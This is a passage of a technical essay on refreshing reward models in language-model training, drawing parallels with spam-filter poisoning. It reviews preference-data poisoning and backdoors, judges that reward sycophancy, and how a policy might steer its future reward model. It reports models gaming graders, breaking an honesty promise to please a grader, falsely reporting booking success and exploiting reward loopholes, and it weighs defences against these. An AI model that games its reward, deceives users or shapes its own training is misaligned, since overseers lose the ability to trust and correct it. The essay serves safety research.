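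The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model mostly gave its original answers about the invented entities and fake news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers contained the planted falsehoods. An attack that made the model write insecure code worked in 60% of open-ended answers, perhaps because the model could already produce the insecure pattern and training only had to make it more likely. With a second training method, the planted claims appeared in only 5% of open-ended answers.

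Hillel and colleagues trained the policy directly on the votes, without a separate reward model or a refresh. They tested models with 7 billion parameters and no commercial safeguards. The experiments show that votes can plant content in a model, but not how many false votes would get past a large provider's filters or how those votes would affect a reward model.

### AI judges

Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes some opportunities for dishonest voting but introduces the judge's own errors. The judge's instructions alone may cause such errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values that sound desirable, such as empathy and social harmony, but were likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model using judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage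 points higher when the instructions emphasised the values than when they suppressed them.

That effect is modest, given that the researchers had searched for harmful values. Randomly chosen values pushed sycophancy in both directions. The judges scored answers against instructions written before training, so the experiment did not test a refresh. But developers who used the same instructions to label each new round of outputs would probably repeat the bias each time.

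A judge also can't correct an error without the information needed to recognise it. In the disputed question-answering experiment, the reward model never received the passage and the policy received only a fragment, so a confident invention could score as well as a true statement. Refreshing the reward model with any number of labels from another judge that hadn't read the passage would not have helped.

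Judges that catch the obvious version of an exploit can also miss subtler ones. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the policy stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel. The filter reduced harmful behaviour in some scenarios, but no version of it worked best in every scenario.

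Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and the same is true of antivirus engines, which can copy each other's verdicts. Judges built from different models may still share errors if they learned from similar data. Majority voting also makes a shared bias worse. If five judges vote independently and each prefers a particular exploit 60% of the time, the majority will choose it 68% of the time.

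The risk of shared errors seems greatest when the judge and the policy are the same model, but these experiments provide little direct evidence of this. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who used the policy's starting model to simulate users' votes in three of their four scenarios. That model was playing users with particular weaknesses rather than judging the answers as well as it could, so the harmful behaviour doesn't show that a model tends to overlook its own mistakes.

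## Whether a policy is rewarded for steering its future reward model

A spammer who sends harmless messages about watches makes no sales from them and benefits only by weakening the filter that will screen the spammer's advertisements after the next retraining. A policy could in principle do the same by writing outputs that score worse now but lead to a reward model that gives higher scores later. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward this, though some changes to the training setup would.

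### The objective for one round and for several

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ_k the reward model's parameters in round k. During that round, developers adjust θ to increase

$$J_k(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\phi_k}(x,y)\right]-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_0)$$

which is the average score of the policy's outputs minus the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Apart from the penalty, each update follows the gradient

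$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\phi_k}(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The policy update raises the probability of outputs that score well under the current reward model, whose parameters φ_k are held constant. Those outputs will later help to determine φ_{k+1}, but φ_{k+1} does not appear in the update formula, so the update can't reward an output for its effect on the next reward model. This holds however often the reward model is refreshed, provided each policy update treats the current scores as fixed.

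A developer who wanted the policy to plan across K rounds would instead maximise the sum

$$J_{\text{total}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}J_k(\theta_k,\phi_k),\qquad \phi_{k+1}=\text{Fit}(D_k)$$

where D_k is the retraining data, including labelled outputs from round k's policy. If each round's policy is a separate choice, the gradient for round k becomes

$$\frac{\partial J_k}{\partial\theta_k}+\sum_{j>k}\frac{\partial J_j}{\partial\phi_j}\,\frac{d\phi_j}{d\theta_k}$$

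The sum on the right measures how round k's outputs change later reward models and how those changes affect later scores. Single-round training leaves out this sum, which corresponds to the spammer's motive for poisoning retraining data.

Suppose a plain style scores 1.0 in each of two rounds. An odd style scores 0.9 in the first round, but training on raters' judgements of it produces a second reward model that scores it 1.5. If the policy is trained to maximise the total over both rounds, the odd style is rewarded more, with 2.4 against 2.0. Single-round training instead rewards the plain style more in the first round, which makes the odd style rarer before the reward model is refreshed.

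A policy could still be rewarded for steering its future reward model if episodes continue past a refresh of the reward model, or if developers choose between whole training runs. A model that reasons about its own training might also steer its future reward model without being rewarded for it.

### Episodes that outlast a refresh

Reinforcement learning credits an action with its return, the sum of the rewards that follow it in the same episode:

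$$G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots$$

A chatbot's answer usually gets one score and the episode ends there, so the reward model can't be refreshed during the episode. But an episode can include more than one conversation. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action, and notes that work from many transcripts could determine a single shared reward.

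If developers rewarded a research agent for a month-long project and refreshed its reward model every week on its interim reports, the first week's reports would receive credit for later scores that they had helped to inflate. Discounting would weaken this effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 actions later counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 actions later for 0.004%. If the agent gets a single undiscounted reward at the end, every action receives full credit for it, however early it came.

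### Selection between training runs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can improve their results by changing their own future data. They call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. Repeated refreshes can give a policy an incentive to steer its reward model, but this incentive is hidden under the single-round objective.

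The researchers built two small tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number loses all its variance at the next step. With squared error, this adds about 0.25 to the current loss and reduces the later loss by the variance removed, σ². The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward and subtracts a full point from the next round's, so constant defection averages −0.5 a round and constant cooperation averages 0. The researchers set the agent to maximise only the current round's reward, so it passes the test if it defects.

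Plain gradient training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now failed, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Each agent's training still rewarded only the current round, but an agent that had been cooperating scored well because of its earlier moves, so the replacement step copied it.

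Something similar could happen if developers ran several training runs with reward refreshes and kept the one with the highest final score. Suppose the early outputs happen to produce an unusually lenient reward model in one run out of ten. Among 20 runs, the chance of at least one such model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, and a run with one will probably look best. Choosing runs by an independent measure of quality would remove most of this advantage. The selection is also much weaker than in Krueger's tests, which selected and copied parameters repeatedly within one experiment.

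Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, failed even without selection between learners. The agent mostly repeated its last move, so most of its defections followed a defection (reward −0.5) and most of its cooperation followed cooperation (reward 0). Cooperating therefore appeared to earn more, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A policy could be misled in the same way if a style caused the refreshed reward model to give higher scores overall and training compared scores from before and after the refresh. GRPO, a common training method for language models, compares each output with others for the same prompt, so a general rise in scores cancels out if the same reward model scores them all.

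To remedy this, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This brought the results of both tests close to normal, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement at every step. The equivalent for reward refresh would be to train several policies and keep swapping their reward models.

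Rotation did not work in the researchers' simulated news recommender, where showing an article increases users' interest in its topic and users who dislike the articles gradually leave. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made it change users' interests and the mix of users faster. All of these systems were tiny, and none was a language model, so the results show that selection can reveal a hidden incentive but not how often it would in practice.

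### When an agent can rig what it learns

A policy could gain from steering its future reward model only if its behaviour can change what that model learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when this is possible for an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it.

In their example, a child must choose between becoming a banker, which yields a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor, which yields 1. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal that parent names. The child's expected reward depends on what the parents would say.

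| What the parents would say | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |
| Each parent equally likely to say either, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The same answer from both, equally likely to be either | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |

In the first case, the child isn't learning anything, because choosing a parent amounts to choosing a goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the expected reward function

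$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\,\mathbb{E}[R\mid h]$$

is the same for every policy π, where h is the history of actions and observations. The condition must also hold from any point partway through.

Uninfluenceable learning is stricter. It requires the right reward function to be a fact about the world that the agent can discover but not change, as when the parents agree. The middle row fails this requirement because in some worlds the answer still depends on which parent the child asks.

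Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess and gives it the goal of winning with that colour. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goals, so that whichever colour it plays, its goal is for the other colour to win. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by reversing them, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning.

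Refreshing a reward model comes close to uninfluenceable learning when the labels are accurate and independent and there are enough comparisons of every kind, because the policy then can't change how raters judge each output. The process becomes riggable if the policy can mislead raters or make useful comparisons disappear. For example, if the reward model overrates flattery, a policy that flatters half the time gives raters both kinds of output to compare, so it loses the bonus at the next refresh. A policy that always flatters keeps the bonus because raters never get that comparison.

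Even then, single-round training doesn't reward the policy for preserving the bonus. Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how its actions affect the learning process and plans over its whole lifetime, so their results describe what such an agent could gain, not what ordinary training would teach.

### Designs that remove the incentive

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when interfering with the reward process helps an agent get more reward. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. For a language model, corrupting the reward model's training data would be an example of the first, and hiding a failed test from the reward model would be an example of the second. The paper proposes design principles for each kind of tampering and concludes that the principles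 together can stop both kinds from being useful to the agent.

One such design makes the reward counterfactual, so the agent pursues the goal it would have learned under a fixed default policy, regardless of what it actually does. In the career example, the child might adopt the career the father would have named, even after asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues show that a method of this kind can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

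A strict version of the idea for language models would train the reward model only on outputs from a fixed reference policy. The current policy could then no longer affect its own reward model. But the reward model would never be trained on the new outputs that made a refresh necessary, so overoptimisation would return. A developer who wants the reward model to learn about new exploits has to let the policy influence the reward model's training data, and rely on the labels and on a training objective that doesn't reward steering.

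### Models that reason about their grader

A capable model may know that it is in training and that something will score its output. If it also had a goal that a different reward model would serve, it could try to steer its future reward model even though training had never rewarded it for doing so.

The best recent evidence is on a related question, whether models try to please whatever scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred another, and the other copy's documents swapped those preferences. Both copies then did the same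 tasks. The researchers counted the model as siding with the grader if each copy leaned towards the style it believed the grader preferred.

The researchers needed two opposed preferences because, in early trials with only one, models tended to assume everyone else shared it. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and in the main coding test it identified the right party each time.

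They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers, while their choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. In one test, the model could complete a task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

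| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. The early figures are harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

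It is unclear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. It differs from o3 in many ways, so the null result doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

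Variety in training may be one reason for the difference. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to suggest that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about the grader helps in every environment while most narrower tricks help in only a few. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This framework could help test explanations like this one.

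Neither Højmark's experiments nor this framework tests whether a policy would accept a lower score now to change a later reward model. In the o3 experiments, the model could adapt to the grader's preferences but could not change them. A model that optimizes only for reward on the current episode would not make the spammer's trade, because the benefit comes after the episode ends. An increase in this kind of reward-seeking is therefore not evidence of steering, and might make steering less likely.

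Redwood Research contrasts such models with "influence-seekers", which would give up current reward to keep their influence on how the AI behaves in deployment. It argues that developers who train away visible reward-seeking could select for influence-seeking, which is harder to notice. Højmark's definition also covers models that please the grader only to avoid modification, but these can't be distinguished in the experiments from models that value reward for its own sake. Other studies have found that some language models change their behaviour to influence how training would alter them.

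There is also evidence that models learn to tamper when training rewards it. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed language models in four games with loopholes, including opportunities for reward tampering and biased self-evaluation, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to. The training reward in those games favoured the exploits, whereas a policy would have to steer a later reward model without that reinforcement.

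A direct test could adapt Højmark's method. One copy of a model would learn from documents that its outputs will be used to train the next reward model, and a second copy would learn that developers will discard its outputs. If the first copy's outputs differed from the second's in a way that lowered its current score, and the difference pushed the next reward model in a direction the first copy favoured, that would be good evidence of steering.

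### Poisoning without an aim

A policy can also corrupt its reward model's data by accident. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how reinforcement learning can spread traits that the reward doesn't target. They use the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$$

Here z indicates whether an output has the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. The trait becomes more common if it tends to occur in outputs that training makes more likely for other reasons.

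Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct, and 60% of the correct ones sound confident, compared with 40% of the wrong ones. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 75%, the share that sound confident rises from 50% to 55%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from the equation closely tracked how traits changed in language models trained with GRPO.

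A trait spreads faster if the reward model favours it directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models this with an equation from population genetics. If outputs with a behaviour score g standard deviations above the alternatives for the same prompt, the log-odds L of the behaviour change with each batch of training at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,g$$

where κη is a constant of the training setup. If κηg is 0.01, a behaviour grows from 1% of outputs to 50% in about 460 batches and reaches 99% after another 460. A related equation for the reward itself, fitted to a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

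The same equation shows why single-round training works against deliberate steering. An output that gives up some of its current score to influence the next reward model has a negative g. If κηg is −0.01, such outputs fall from 1% of the total to 0.1% in about 230 batches. Steering that leaves the current score unchanged has a g of zero, so training neither encourages nor removes it.

An exploit with a positive g spreads because the current reward model overrates it, whether or not the policy plans to damage the next refresh. By the time developers collect new labels, the exploit may be in almost every output, which leaves raters few useful comparisons, or it may have become persuasive enough to win their approval. The next reward model then keeps or increases the bonus, and the exploit continues to spread.

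*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) shows how much this sort of feedback can change a model. A 2-billion-parameter language model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then gave each answer a mark from 0 to 9, which served as the reward. When marking, the model was rewarded only for giving a valid number, not for giving a high one. But because the same model wrote and marked the answers, every update to the policy also changed the grader.

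Zhong ran this 60 times, with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order within each version of the marking question. The runs still diverged widely. Some models wrote that they had feelings, one produced strings of hyphenated words, and another wrote that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. This was a toy project with no separate reward model and no outside labels, so the drift was probably much larger than it would be with independent raters.

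Repeated refreshes can make a policy's exploits look designed to fool raters. Suppose a policy has 100 exploits. Ninety are obvious, and raters have a 95% chance of catching each one at any refresh. The other ten are subtle, and the chance is only 20%. Training removes whatever raters catch. On average, 4.5 obvious exploits and 8 subtle ones survive the first refresh, so the subtle share rises from 10% to 64%. After the second refresh it is 97%. A spammer who kept only the messages that got past the filter would end up with a similar collection, but here the selection comes from the refreshes, and the policy doesn't need to know about them.

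## Defences: screening data, limiting sources and testing before release

An operator can defend a model against bad training data by screening the data, limiting how much any one source contributes, or testing the new model before release. The operator can do this without knowing whether anyone meant to do harm. Researchers developed most of these defences for spam filters and other detectors. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 tested some of them on training data for language models and reward models, but they screened fixed datasets, not data from a policy that was still changing. How well the defences would work in a reward model refresh therefore mostly has to be inferred.

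### Rejecting messages that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences against their own attacks on SpamBayes. One of them, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how much each new message damages the filter. The operator randomly draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from mail collected earlier, trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on those 20 plus the new message, and runs both on the validation messages. The operator does this for five random draws and rejects the message if adding it causes too many extra errors on average.

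The training set has only ten ham and ten spam messages so that the effect of a single message is visible. A word that has appeared in one ham message scores 0.25, which is evidence of ham. One dictionary attack message raises that score to 0.48, which SpamBayes ignores because it is so close to neutral. The same message raises the score of a word the filter has never seen from 0.5 to 0.75, making it evidence of spam. The attack message changes the scores of tens of thousands of words.

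In the test, every dictionary attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of about 25 in the validation set. Ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those figures caught all the attack messages, across seven variants of the attack, without rejecting any of the 120 ordinary spam messages. The experiment was small, and Nelson and colleagues planned larger ones. A dictionary split across many shorter messages would presumably do less damage per message and be harder to catch.

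RONI could not distinguish focused attacks from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets an email that hasn't arrived yet, such as a rival's bid, so the validation messages may contain few of the words it poisons.

Testing each comparison separately would be impractical in a reward refresh. Five trials for each of 100,000 comparisons would take 500,000 extra training runs, and a single comparison would rarely make a measurable difference. A developer could instead test one rater at a time by training the reward model with and without that rater's labels and checking its accuracy on trusted comparisons. This might expose a rater who makes many mistakes of the same kind, but it would miss a backdoor like the one Rando and Tramèr planted unless some of the trusted comparisons contained the trigger.

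The method could also reject good labels. Suppose the trusted comparisons come from raters who preferred responses containing a particular exploit 60% of the time. If better-informed raters later mark those responses down, training on their labels will make the reward model less accurate on the trusted set, and the developer will discard labels that could have corrected the model.

### Adjusting the thresholds

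The other defence that Nelson and colleagues tested keeps the poisoned messages but changes the score thresholds SpamBayes uses to classify messages as spam or ham. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham but tends to raise those of spam too. If spam still scores higher than ham after the attack, new thresholds could separate them.

The operator trains a filter on half of the data and scores the other half. For any possible threshold t, let S(t) be the number of spam messages that score below t and H(t) the number of ham messages that score above it. The operator then calculates

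$$g(t)=\frac{S(t)}{S(t)+H(t)}$$

The lower threshold goes where g is 0.05, so there are 19 ham messages above it for every spam message below it. The upper threshold goes where g is 0.95, so there are 19 spam messages below it for every ham message above it. The researchers also tried 0.10 and 0.90, which leaves a narrower "unsure" range.

With these thresholds, the filter labelled no ham as spam at any attack strength, and only a moderate amount of ham as "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up only 1% of the training data. Presumably some ham scored nearly as high as spam, which pushed the upper threshold above most of the spam. Users would no longer lose legitimate mail to the spam folder, but they would have to sort most of the spam themselves.

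Moving the threshold would do little to protect a reward model, because training the policy mostly depends on which outputs score higher than others. If poisoned data add three points only to outputs that flatter the user, those outputs keep the extra three points wherever the threshold is set.

### Removing outliers

Operators can also discard unusual examples or use statistics that unusual examples barely affect. Rubinstein and colleagues used such statistics in ANTIDOTE, their defence against attackers who add useless traffic to a network until the detector accepts large variations as normal.

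ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, instead of variance. The measurements 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.4 and a median absolute deviation of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 36 but the median absolute deviation is still 1.

ANTIDOTE finds the traffic patterns that vary most by this measure. It also sets the alarm level using a Laplace distribution of prediction errors instead of the bell curve the original detector assumed, because large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts.

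ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector when there was no attack. Under moderate poisoning, it rejected more of the poisoned training data and caught far more of the later floods than the original detector. It protected nearly every route through the network.

But the median is reliable only while most of the data are unpoisoned. An attacker who supplies more than half of the measurements can choose the median. Rubinstein and colleagues set aside theories in which an all-knowing adversary produces all the data, because they considered that assumption unrealistic for many practical attacks. In an ordinary reward refresh, the policy does produce all the outputs, though it is not all-knowing.

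Outlier removal could then make matters worse. If 99% of a policy's outputs flatter the user, a filter might discard the other 1% as outliers, leaving raters with no unflattering outputs to compare with the flattering ones.

### How much damage a filter can rule out

A defence that stops every known attack might still fail against a new one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates the most damage any attack could do if its examples had to pass a given filter.

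Their filter finds the centroid, or average position, of each class and then applies two tests to each example. The "sphere" test rejects an example that lies too far from the centroid of its own class. The "slab" test measures that distance only along the line between the two centroids, so it rejects examples that lie too far towards the other class or away from it.

Suppose there are n clean examples and the attacker adds εn poisoned ones. For any model θ, the damage is limited by

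$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

where ℓ is the training loss and F is the set of examples that the filter accepts. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on all the data, so its loss can't exceed that of any other model θ on the same data. The poisoned examples can contribute at most ε times the loss of the worst example that passes the filter. If some model has an average loss of 0.02 on clean data and a loss of at most 0.2 on anything the filter accepts, then with ε = 0.3 the bound is 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08.

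To find the lowest bound, the researchers repeatedly picked the accepted example that was worst for the current model and adjusted the model to handle it better. The examples they picked also formed an attack, which they could use to check whether the bound was realistic.

The results depended heavily on the data. In a test on handwritten 1s and 7s, the researchers added 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. No attack they tried raised the error rate above 4%, and the calculated upper bound was 7%. The corresponding bound for telling pictures of dogs from fish was 10%. But on a set of 25,000 film reviews, adding only 3% poisoned examples raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained almost 90,000 distinct words, many irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, which gave the attacker more ways to do harm with reviews that didn't look unusual. Emails were also easier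 to attack than the images, so the image results are probably a poor guide to spam filters.

All these filters used the true centroids, which a real operator doesn't know. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, the attack on the handwritten digits raised the error rate to 40%. The poisoned examples shifted the centroids, so the filter accepted examples far outside its original limits. With at most 5% poison, the researchers could still certify that the damage was small.

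An operator can avoid this problem by building the filter from data collected before any attacker could interfere. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) proves that under certain conditions such a filter makes the attacker's goal unreachable, no matter how many poisoned examples arrive. The centroid detector lacked this protection because its accepted region moved with each attack point. However, a fixed filter will reject more and more ordinary data as it drifts.

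Later attacks evaded outlier filters by placing poisoned examples close together, so that none looked isolated, and by treating the filter's limits as constraints when searching for the most harmful examples. Six defences, including a sphere and slab filter, also failed to stop Yang and colleagues' relabelled malware.

The certified bounds don't apply to most modern reward models, because they require a convex loss, where training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Neural networks don't have a convex loss. The calculation also needs clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare designs, not to guarantee how a working system will perform.

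### Screening preference data

Recent tests on preference data and other data used to align language models have been discouraging. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes an attack that taught a language model to refuse requests it should have answered, and tests a filter that discards the examples with the highest training loss, on the theory that a model learns honest examples faster than poisoned ones. In a set of 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, discarding half of the data removed only 48% of the poison, so the poisoned share stayed at about 1%. The filter failed because refusing is easier to learn than writing a proper answer, which gave the poisoned examples a low loss.

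*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested two detectors on poisoned preference pairs for image generators. One flagged pairs whose preferred image had an unusually low reward score, and the other flagged pairs whose preferred image scored unusually low relative to the rejected one. With the cut-off set to flag 5% of clean pairs, the better detector caught 8.6% of the poisoned pairs and the other caught 4.5%, slightly worse than chance. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 1,000 poisoned, the better detector would catch 86 poisoned pairs and discard 4,950 clean ones.

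The paper also argues that regularisation, which penalises a reward model for relying too heavily on any one pattern, would not be enough. It can shrink the bonus that poisoned pairs give to a feature, but reinforcement learning then amplifies the bonus that remains.

*SAFER* (2025) tested using reward scores to choose which comparisons to remove when cleaning preference data. Discarding up to 10% of the data this way changed the safety scores of two reward models by about one point at most, so reward scores seem to be a poor guide to which labels are wrong. They could be even worse in a refresh, because if the reward model overrates an exploit, its scores would make correct labels against the exploit look like mistakes.

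### Limiting what one source contributes

Limiting how much data each source can supply reduces the harm from bad examples that screening misses. Bursztein recommends preventing any small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples per user or give less weight to each additional report from the same user.

Suppose a user's first report counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. Someone who files 1,000 reports then has a total weight of about 7.5. But 1,000 accounts with one report each still have a total weight of 1,000, so the rule works only if accounts are hard to get. Bursztein notes that limiting how often an account or IP address can test a detector encourages attackers to create or buy more accounts and addresses, and limits on reports would presumably do the same.

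The rule could apply almost unchanged to raters in a reward refresh. If each rater could label at most 50 comparisons, an attacker like the one Rando and Tramèr simulated would need five dishonest raters to corrupt the smaller reward model and 42 to corrupt the policy reliably. A limit wouldn't help if all raters shared the same bias, because dividing the work differently wouldn't remove it.

Some systems need no raters. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a fixed rule scores the policy's answers, for example by checking them, the training data contains no outside preference labels for an attacker to poison. It also cites work showing that an attacker can still poison such training if untrusted computers generate some of the answers. Checking rules are also available only for some tasks.

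A limit on outputs can't work unchanged, because the policy is the only source. A developer who wanted the policy to supply at most half of the outputs would have to match each of them with one from somewhere else. The benefit depends on how many of the added outputs contain the same exploit. If the exploit appears in a share p of the policy's outputs and a share q of the others, the chance that a mixed pair contains it exactly once is

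$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)$$

The table assumes that 99% of the policy's outputs contain the exploit. The other percentages are also only illustrations.

| Where the second output comes from | Share with the exploit | Useful comparisons per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The current policy | 99% | 20 |
| Another model trained against the same reward model | 90% | 108 |
| People | 10% | 892 |
| A policy from before the exploit spread | 0.1% | 989 |

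Another model may therefore add little if it learned from the same reward model.

Older policies seem to be the best source in the table, but comparisons with their answers can mislead. If the new policy has also become more accurate, raters might prefer its answers 70% of the time despite the exploit. A reward model trained only on pairs of new and old answers could fit those choices by giving the exploit a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, because the exploit and the added accuracy appear together in the new answers. Answers written by people raise a similar problem because they differ from the policy's in many ways at once. A developer could reduce the problem by having someone edit the exploit out of a new answer and asking raters to compare the two versions.

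Limiting the newest data also has a drawback. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling all past comparisons, but they also tried keeping the dataset the same size by sampling from every round. With equal sampling, only a quarter of the comparisons used in the fourth round would come from that round. The worst of the combinations they highlighted used equal sampling and also continued from the previous policy. Continuing was risky in itself, so the sampling may not have been the main cause.

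Any limit an operator sets on sources requires a record of where each example came from. Yang and colleagues advise dataset builders to keep such records and to distinguish public submissions from trusted collections. When refreshing a reward model, a developer who had recorded the policy version, prompt source and rater for each example could remove one source's contributions after discovering a problem.

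### Testing a model before release

Poisoned data cause harm only if the operator releases the model trained on them. Bursztein recommends releasing a new classifier only if it correctly classifies a "golden" dataset, a curated set of attacks and ordinary content. He also recommends comparing it with the previous version. The operator can do this through a "dark launch", in which both versions process the same live traffic but only the old one's verdicts take effect, by releasing the new version to a small part of the traffic, or by running it on past data.

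These checks find different problems. Suppose an attack makes a filter block one newsletter, and two of the 10,000 messages in the golden set are from that newsletter. The filter's accuracy would fall by 0.02 percentage points. In a dark launch with a million messages, the two versions might classify 2,000 differently, and an analyst reviewing them would probably notice that many came from the same sender.

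An accuracy figure can also hide damage in one area. *SAFER* tested the effect of flipping between 0.5% and 5% of preference labels. Flipping labels chosen by reward score harmed both safety and general chat ability, and one model's chat score fell from 88.8 with the fewest flips to 57.5 with the most. Flips aimed at safety-related features did more selective damage. A test of general chat could easily miss that damage, so a developer would need a separate pass mark for each area.

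A fixed golden set can't directly test for an exploit that nobody had thought of when the set was made. If an exploit appears in a share q of the examples from which a developer draws a test set of n items, the chance that the set contains none is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If 0.1% of items show the exploit, a test set of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. With 10,000 items, the chance falls below 0.01%. A larger set doesn't help if the exploit didn't exist when the items were collected, because none of them will show it. The test could then detect the exploit only indirectly, if learning it also made the model worse at something in the set. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model had almost the same test accuracy as before, yet the next policy found new exploits in it.

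A reward model can also pass a test and still fail on slightly different inputs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) took only pairs that reward models had ranked correctly and searched for changes to the input that would make the worse response score at least as high as the better one. It found such changes for many pairs. A policy in training also searches for high-scoring outputs, though less directly, so it may find these errors even if the reward model passes every item in the golden set.

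A developer could adapt the dark launch by scoring the policy's latest outputs with both the old and new reward models. Raters would then examine the pairs of outputs that the models ranked differently. This should show what the refresh changed, but it would miss an exploit that both models overrate.

A trial training run would be a stronger test than checking the reward model alone, because an exploit often becomes common only after a policy has trained against the reward model. The developer would train a temporary policy against the new reward model, and raters who hadn't supplied the reward model's training labels would judge the temporary policy's outputs. The developer would use the reward model for the main policy only after this check. The trial is expensive, and raters could still miss a persuasive exploit. User approval is not enough either, as OpenAI found when its sycophantic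 update did well in a small trial.

Operators also need a way to undo a bad release. Bursztein advises having controls to delay or halt processing while engineers investigate, and practising the response in advance. For a reward refresh, that would mean saving earlier versions of both the reward model and the policy, because restoring only the reward model would leave the policy with any exploits it had already learned.

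### The cost of rejecting surprises

Most of these defences work by restricting change. Outlier filters reject unusual examples, limits on new data slow the model's response to such examples, and release tests can block a version that differs too much from the previous one. But operators retrain because attackers and policies behave in new ways, so rejecting unusual data can defeat the purpose of retraining.

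Suppose an operator receives 300 files from new malware families each month, along with 100 poisoned files. A filter that removes 80% of both leaves 20 poisoned files and 60 useful ones. The operator would then need five months to collect 300 useful files, and if the malware families change in that time, the detector may never catch up.

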